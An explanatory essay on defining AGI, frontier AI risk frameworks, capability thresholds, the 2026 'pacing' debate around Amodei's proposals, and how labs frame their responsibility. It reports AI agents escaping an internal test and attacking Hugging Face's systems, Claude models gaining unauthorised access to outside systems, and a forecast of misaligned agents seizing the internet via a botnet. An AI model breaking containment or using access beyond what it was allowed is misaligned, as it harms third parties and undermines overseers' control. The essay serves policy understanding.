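# Safety and governance of AGI development: must risk frameworks keep pace with technical progress?

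## What AGI and risk frameworks are, and how they came to be linked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had AGI in its mission statement since 2018, and other large developers are working toward the same goal or a similar one. A risk framework is a document in which such a company sets out how it will find, measure and limit the severe risks of its most capable models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

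AGI and risk frameworks are debated together because many people who build or study advanced AI believe that progress toward AGI is acceptable only if the institutions for managing its risks advance with it. Some critics think this condition is far too lenient on AI companies, while others think it is too strict.

### What counts as AGI

As Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001 as the title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Neither use specified which tasks a machine has to master or which people it has to match, and later definitions differ mostly on those two points.

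OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding bar. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that, to meet it, an AI would have to be the one an employer would rather hire for almost any job. An advantage of this definition is that one can at least try to measure economic value. But some abilities that most people would call intelligent, such as emotional insight, have no clear market price. Economic value also appears only once somebody puts a system to work, so a machine could have all the necessary skills and still not count as AGI because a law or a cautious customer kept it out of use.

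Those two criticisms come from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a group at Google DeepMind. Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaces a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. It rates systems on generality, the range of non-physical tasks they can do, and performance, how well they do those tasks compared with adults who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging. They also matched other definitions of AGI to these levels, placing OpenAI's at Virtuoso and several older ones at Competent. Two people can therefore agree that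 "AGI" is near when one means a system as good as the median skilled adult and the other means one that matches the top 1%. However, the paper doesn't provide a test for the levels or specify what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a test for AGI in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, they derived ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but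 zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store long-term memories. The equal weights are also debatable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the underlying theory comes from psychology and was not designed to judge AI, and that AI researchers later chose how to weight the scores and adapt the tests.

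Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose testing a system on ten faculties. Their list overlaps with the earlier ten and adds attention, social cognition and the monitoring of one's own thinking. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, and the results would show what percentage of them the system beats on each faculty, without combining these into a total. The researchers expect that a system below the median on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real work. They found large gaps in the available tests for several faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, so nobody can yet run the whole procedure.

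Recent claims of AGI show how much the choice of definition matters. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported. Days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Huang nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had named a definition or a test.

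The consultancy Forrester defined AGI in August 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets this definition. The main evidence is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing, and scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that OpenAI had adapted to preserve the model's reasoning between moves.

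But Forrester also reports that Astra loses whatever it learns in a session when the session ends, and that the lowest stage of its definition asks only for effective work in a specific domain under close supervision. A system with these limits fails the other definitions. Without memory between sessions, it cannot get full marks for long-term memory storage, so it cannot reach the 100% that Hendrycks and colleagues require. A system that needs close supervision is also hardly "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's own Charter requires. Whether Astra counts as AGI therefore depends on the definition. Forrester's is rather permissive, though some are more so. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first large language models because he considers them to have been general even when they were barely articulate.

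Some critics conclude that the term AGI is too loose to govern by. Companies' risk frameworks mostly avoid this problem because they cover narrower abilities that can make a system dangerous even if it is not AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out all of AI research without human help. Even the coding company Magic built its *AGI Readiness Policy* around cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication and biological weapons.

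### Thresholds, safeguards and if-then commitments

A framework applies to a company's frontier models, which are among the most capable models that exist at the time. An analysis by the California Assembly describes them as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The models that qualify change quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far less capable than the leading models.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in a framework, at which the company must strengthen its protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found such thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks. The most common ones concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. METR quotes one of OpenAI's thresholds, which a model reaches when it can give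 a "novice" (somebody with basic relevant training) meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. Some frameworks also cover misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers did not intend.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or scale of harm. A developer can restrict who uses a model, monitor what they do with it, or train the model to refuse certain requests. The developer can also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because a thief who copies them has the model.

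An if-then commitment ties a threshold to a safeguard: if a model can do X, then the company will have Y in place before going further. For example, if a model can give the novice that kind of help, then OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have used if-then rules for decades, and Morris and colleagues note that biosafety levels inspired Anthropic's first framework. A laboratory that grows baker's yeast needs a clean bench and a sink, but one that studies Ebola needs sealed rooms and suits with their own air supply before the virus arrives. The rule specifies what a laboratory must have in place before it works on Ebola, so nobody has to predict when it will want to. This is much of the appeal of if-then commitments in AI, where experts disagree by decades about when advances will come. The comparison is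 weaker in one respect, because a virologist knows what is in the vial, whereas an AI developer finds out what a model can do by building and testing it, and the tests can miss things.

### From a philosopher's proposal to the Seoul commitments

The idea behind risk frameworks predates any model that needed one. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for "differential technological development", which meant holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones to influence the order in which they arrive. He was advising humanity in general, not any particular company.

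In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on containment for genetic engineering experiments. The AI meeting produced 23 principles. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that precautions should be proportionate to a risk's expected impact. The principles set no thresholds and were not binding. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, by contrast, was a company's promise about its own conduct, and included a pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

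Risk frameworks in the present sense began in 2023, when METR introduced the concept. Anthropic published the first one that September. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", each with dangerous abilities to look for and corresponding safeguards. Morris and colleagues, who were finishing their scale of AGI levels at about the same time, suggested that an AGI test should include items matched to Anthropic's levels, so that each level of AGI would be linked to specific risks and safeguards. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

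At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

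Twelve of those twenty have now published a framework, according to the newest count, from *Silent Revision* (2026), a September study of how companies rewrite these documents. The count matches METR's December 2025 list of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM has summarised its existing practices and Samsung has a framework for on-device AI, while the other six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, have published nothing similar.

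*Silent Revision* also states that every major frontier developer publishes a framework, which is an overstatement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading companies in July and found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires its signatories to maintain a risk framework, and a California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish one. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in February's *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

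### Five positions

People who agree on these facts disagree about what should follow. Many, including a good number inside the companies, think development may continue as long as safeguards keep up with capability, and should slow down when they fall behind. Advocates of outside control accept the need for frameworks but want governments or independent bodies to set the rules and check compliance, because a company under commercial pressure is a poor judge of its own work. Those who call for a halt say nobody should build more capable systems until somebody has shown they can be made safe. Another group thinks AGI is the wrong thing to govern and wants rules for particular systems, uses and harms instead. Opponents of restraint argue that slowing down does more harm than good, because it forfeits benefits and lets rivals gain ground.

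## The argument that safeguards must advance with capability

The view that AI development may continue only while safeguards keep up with it rests on four premises and a conclusion:

1. As AI systems become more capable, the harm they could do grows.
2. Safeguards do not appear by themselves, and building them takes time.
3. Some of the possible harms are irreversible.
4. Market incentives reward speed.
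5. Therefore, institutions must make further progress conditional on adequate protection.

If any one of the premises were false, a simpler policy would be enough. If all harms were reversible, companies could release a model, see what went wrong and fix it, as they do with most software. But nobody can recall stolen model weights or a pathogen that has begun to spread. And if the market rewarded caution, companies would wait for safeguards without being required to.

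Premise 4 has support inside the frontier AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but any developer that slows while the others race loses ground.

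The rival positions disagree with the argument at different points. Advocates of outside control accept all four premises. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, calls recent misbehaviour by AI agents a warning shot and argues that much digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably control their models. Advocates of outside control disagree with the companies about which institutions should judge whether protection is adequate.

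Those who call for a halt accept the premises too, but deny the conclusion's assumption that developers can achieve adequate protection while they keep building more capable systems. People who think AGI is the wrong thing to govern deny premise 1 in its general form, because they believe harm depends more on what people use a system for than on its overall capability. Some opponents of restraint deny premise 2 because they expect competition and better AI to produce the safeguards. Others accept the premises but reject the conclusion because of the harm they expect from a slowdown.

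### Pacing

The conclusion leaves open what a developer should do when safeguards fall behind. In 2026, many people who held this view settled on pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains, without halting development, so that safeguards can catch up. Sharma (2026) explains in *From AI race to AI brakes* that a company might delay a large training run, hold back a release, restrict access to a dangerous ability or wait for outside evaluations before continuing.

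The July statement made the word "pacing" common. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this wording let people sign even if they disagreed about whether the time to slow down had come. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably.

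Many people signed, but their agreement was limited. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes from their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

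By September, some senior people wanted to slow down soon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across the industry.

### Amodei's plan

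The most developed recent statement of the argument is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down.

One argument for strengthening safeguards as capability grows is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei fears that, left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

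OpenAI's figures partly support this. According to Fortune (2026), the company ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because agents now do much of that work. AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning.

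Amodei's other reason is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company's systems. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that is equally misaligned but much more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

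That forecast is Amodei's personal judgement, and he offers no calculation for it. His argument depends on capability growing faster than misalignment shrinks, so it can hold without an exact date. OpenAI was not the only company to have such trouble. Sharma reports that Anthropic found three cases in its own evaluations in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems.

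Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
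2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, partly because of antitrust law.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators come first because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for other companies, but the rest of the plan depends much more on what others do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei does not want American companies to slow down alone if Chinese ones are free to keep advancing. He would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, hoping that a wider American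 lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate.

Amodei would begin international talks with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement might set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

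Amodei had rejected earlier calls to slow down, including the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asking for a pause. He asked its supporters, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour researchers need to study, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

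This is a good reply to anyone who wanted a pause only for alignment research, but time has other uses, and Amodei now values it for public deliberation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Slow institutions would also have benefited from an early start in 2023, regardless of how much researchers could have learned from the models of that time.

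### Who endorsed it

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who leads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his July proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

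*Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed the plan but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had already disagreed with the July statement. According to Semafor, he argued that superintelligence should not belong to only a few institutions.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a significant slowdown, saying the United States must not surrender its lead over China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, so they can agree not to build superintelligence if they think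 it is too dangerous.

Rivals could endorse the essay fairly easily because it didn't specify how much anyone should slow down. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid.

By the time Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. Amodei now proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and measures to pace the frontier. For the speed limit, he suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He said Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself.

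### Why the timing of a delay matters

A short delay at the right moment can achieve more than a long one. The figures in the following example are illustrative, not forecasts.

Suppose that critical capability, the level at which a model could cause a catastrophe, is 12 months away, and that the necessary safeguards will take 18 months to develop. Researchers can do the first 9 months of that work on existing models, but the last 9 require a near-critical model, which is due at month 9.

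| Policy | Near-critical model | Critical capability | Safeguards ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months late |
| Half speed throughout | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 27 | 3 months late |
| Slower only after month 9 | Month 9 | Month 18 | Month 18 | Just in time |

Halving the pace throughout delays critical capability by a year, but the safeguards are still not ready in time, because the researchers finish their early work at month 9 and then wait until month 18 for the model they need. Extending only the last stretch, from 3 months to 9, delays critical capability by 6 months, and the safeguards are ready when it arrives.

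The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let the near-critical model arrive at month *N* and critical capability at month *C*, and let the early and late safety work take *E* and *L* months. The late work cannot start until the researchers have finished the early work and received the near-critical model. The safeguards are therefore ready at month max(*E*, *N*) + *L*. They are in time only if this is no later than *C*, so *C* − *N* must be at least *L*. A delay that falls entirely before month *N* moves *N* and *C* together and does not widen that gap. The developer could open a gap of 9 months by slowing evenly only by cutting the pace to a third, which would postpone critical capability by 24 months instead of 6.

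The example favours late slowing in some ways, because it assumes that the developer recognises the near-critical model when it arrives, that no rival overtakes the developer during the 9 months, and that the late work takes no longer than planned. If that work took 10 months, the safeguards would be late again.

Real proposals also differ in how much delay they would cause. Eli Lifland's AI Futures Project, which models how AI progress might unfold, estimated the effects of several in his *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Delaying a pretraining run (the long first phase of training a model) by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day waiting period for as long as AI was accelerating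 AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay those two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The difference probably arises because a waiting period recurs with every new model and prevents developers from using the best available tool to build the next one. All these estimates are the middle of wide ranges and depend on the group's assumptions about how fast AI would improve itself.

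### Whether safety work can proceed without capability work

Pacing makes sense only if a developer can slow capability work while safety work continues. Amodei's reply to the 2023 letter gives some reason to doubt that this is possible. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, some safety work had to wait for stronger models, and slowing capability too early would have delayed that work too, as in the half-speed case above.

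Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Powerful, aligned AI could secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. But Pachocki warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness, and a model can only defend people if its developers can trust it.

Safety research can also advance capability. A technique that makes a model follow its developer's intentions more reliably improves safety, but it also makes the model more useful and easier to sell. Anthropic's waiting period restricts what the company does with a new model, rather than classifying techniques as safety or capability work. For 14 days, researchers may use the model to study safety but not to improve the capabilities of future models. Someone still has to decide which projects count as capability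 research, and a company in a hurry has a reason to classify borderline projects as safety research.

Capability can be paced even though safety research and capability research overlap. Once a near-critical model exists, researchers can test it, look for the causes of its failures and study its internal workings without training a stronger one. The overlap is therefore a serious objection to slowing everything early, but a weaker objection to holding capability steady once researchers have the model they need for the remaining safety work.

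### Whether developers would use the time well

Amodei wants companies to spend the extra time on alignment, interpretability (the science of what happens inside AI models), testing and what he calls operational excellence. There is little evidence so far of how much a slowdown achieves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that the company's Astra model might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused Astra's training for a little more than two weeks before releasing the model to a limited set of users. Just after that release, Pachocki warned that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough. The pause gave OpenAI time to work on particular protections, but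 it was far too short to solve that larger problem.

Lifland doubts that even Amodei's year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek that agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, goes further and compares Amodei to a driver who merely slows down in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

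Safety work may lack staff and computing power as well as time. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before the September essay, warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Sharma. If commercial pressure keeps these resources away from safety work, slowing development will not remove that pressure. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts AI can be built safely but does not explain why he believes this, or how he would discover that he was wrong in time to stop.

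A partial answer is to make the end of a slowdown depend on results. Amodei's definition of pacing partly does this, since it requires outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken adequate time to align and safeguard their models. A results-based end also follows from the conclusion that safeguards must advance with capability, because a fixed delay can end before the safeguards are ready.

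Lifland accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous training and releases, but expects their judgements to be disputed because the science of risk assessment is so immature. For now he has more confidence in caps on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. A regulator could apply such a cap without judging whether a model is safe, but progress would then no longer depend directly on the strength of safeguards.

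## How AI companies describe their responsibility for AGI

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all trying to build advanced AI, which they warn could be catastrophic. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, found their stated missions remarkably similar. Google DeepMind aims to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, OpenAI declares in its Charter that its primary duty is to humanity, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

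AI companies that fear AGI give reasons beyond their mission to benefit humanity for helping to create it. They argue that a careful developer has to be at the frontier to have influence, that society adapts best when new abilities arrive gradually, and that competition can push developers toward safety.

### Why a careful developer would build AGI

OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Unlike an outside campaigner, the company with the most capable model decides how to train, test and release it, and governments and competitors have reason to listen to that company.

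Anthropic added a scientific reason in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), similar to Amodei's point that researchers could learn little about alignment from weak models. A safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so safety researchers need access to the most capable systems. Anthropic acknowledged that building such systems could speed up the race it worried about. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

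Anthropic also said it should change course if the evidence suggested that nobody could make advanced AI safe. Its job would then be to present that evidence and urge the world to prevent dangerous systems. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

The case for being at the frontier assumes that others will build AGI anyway and that the company making the case is more careful than its rivals. Any developer can believe this about itself. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to control AGI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly over safety. As a result, three leading developers were competing instead of one.

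In its Charter, OpenAI partly addresses the problem of competition. It pledges that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" is close to reaching AGI ahead of it, OpenAI will give up the race and help that project instead. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The pledge follows from OpenAI's own reasoning, because a company that entered the race to ensure that a careful developer won does not need to keep competing when another careful developer is about to succeed.

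But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was sufficiently careful and how close it was to AGI. The promise is also hard to apply when several companies are close together at the frontier, with no clear leader. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critique of OpenAI's restructuring by lawyers and policy advocates from two nonprofits, asks the company to confirm that it still stands by the promise and explain how it has prepared to keep it. It also cites an interview in which Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, so the promise may soon matter in practice.

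### Gradual release

OpenAI releases models in succession and learns from how people use each one, a strategy it calls iterative deployment. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition, unlike a sudden jump to a far more powerful system, would give people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) traces the strategy to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose weights OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. Altman now considers that fear misplaced. He also argues that no developer can secure a good future alone. If models make it easier to create a new pathogen, society will need countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and if models become better at hacking, people should use them quickly to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software.

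Altman and Pachocki have compared this approach to road safety, where better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made cars safe enough for widespread use without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI also supports broad release for a political reason, because it considers a future in which many people hold power safer than one in which a few companies, governments or individuals do.

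GPT-2 is weak evidence for the strategy because it shows only that one early warning was wrong about one model, which was far too limited to do catastrophic harm. Learning from release also works only if society can survive and correct the mistakes. Altman partly allows for this by promising to be cautious when the risks are uncertain and to relax restrictions as evidence accumulates.

More seriously, a model can do harm before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so the public had no earlier version of them to adapt to. OpenAI has since changed how it handles unreleased models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, employee use and public release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. During research, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access because it cannot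 yet rely on their alignment to prevent harm. Iterative deployment still makes sense for risks from public use, but it can't replace containment during training.

### Turning competition toward safety

Anthropic hopes that when one company adopts a safety practice, rivals will copy it to compete for the same employees, customers and public trust. It calls this a "race to the top". The first company would lose its advantage, but the whole industry would become safer. Risk frameworks spread somewhat like this after Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators on the same day that Amodei did.

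These examples support the idea for practices that place relatively little burden on a company. Slowing down is a much greater burden, and Anthropic itself has dropped an earlier commitment to pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. But OpenAI also complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and wants shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

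OpenAI proposes two principles for those standards. The first would limit how much smarter than people AI can become, though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on how reliably people can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour by monitoring the model's reasoning and actions.

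OpenAI would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. OpenAI describes it as the closest thing the company has to a measure of a model's IQ, and has begun publishing its own progress on it. To compare results, companies would have to use the same text and adjust for the different ways their models divide it up. Even then, perplexity would not directly show whether a model could build a weapon or deceive its developers.

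OpenAI wanted coordination well before 2026. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, and that an international authority should eventually inspect the most powerful projects. The company has argued for limits on competition for years and is still one of the strongest AI developers.

### The Charter and the 2026 principles

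Altman's *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is the same as in the Charter, but much of the rest differs.

The new document omits the promise to stop and assist a rival, the primary duty to humanity, the pledge to minimise conflicts of interest, and the Charter's warning about a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. The closest substitute for the promise to assist a rival is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This prediction does not commit OpenAI to cooperating or giving way to anyone, but it covers more situations than the old promise because it does not depend on a rival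 being close to AGI.

The Charter concentrated on making AGI itself safe. Altman's main addition on safety is resilience, meaning that society should also be able to withstand what AI makes possible. His other new idea, under "adaptability", is a promise to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. As an example, he says OpenAI might one day have to trade some of its users' freedom for more resilience. The Decoder interprets this principle as OpenAI reserving the right to change course.

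The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, with the stop-and-assist promise intact. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general also require the company to adopt the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Some coverage treated the new principles as a replacement for the Charter, and ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* incorrectly said the promise had been deleted.

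OpenAI therefore has two different statements of principle. In June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles, rather than the Charter's, as the guide to its policy work. Altman's document doesn't mention the Charter or explain why the promise is missing from the new list, which falls short of the company's new policy of being transparent about changes to its principles.

In its tax filings, OpenAI has also removed the word "safely" from its stated mission of building AI that safely benefits humanity. Fortune (2026) quotes the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who fears that OpenAI's boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither board's mission mentions it. However, the shorter wording matches the mission sentence in the Charter, which dates from 2018, and the 2025 agreements impose separate safety duties, whose enforcement matters more than the missing word.

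### Google DeepMind's technical approach

Google DeepMind describes its responsibility mostly as a set of engineering problems. Its April 2025 statement, *Taking a Responsible Path to AGI*, accompanied a long technical paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which divides the risks into four groups:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm.
- **Misalignment:** the model knowingly does something its developers did not intend.
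- **Mistakes:** the model causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. For misuse, it proposes finding dangerous abilities early, then restricting access and protecting the model's weights. It proposes two defences against misalignment. Developers should try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to check alone. They should also monitor and restrict the model in case it is misaligned anyway, so that a training failure doesn't necessarily lead to disaster.

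Much of this plan relies on the assumption that capability will not jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort, which the researchers call approximate continuity. If so, developers can learn from each model before building a much stronger one. But the assumption is about progress relative to those inputs, not calendar time. If AI automates AI research, years' worth of research effort could go into a few months, and progress could be smooth by the paper's measure yet too fast for institutions to follow.

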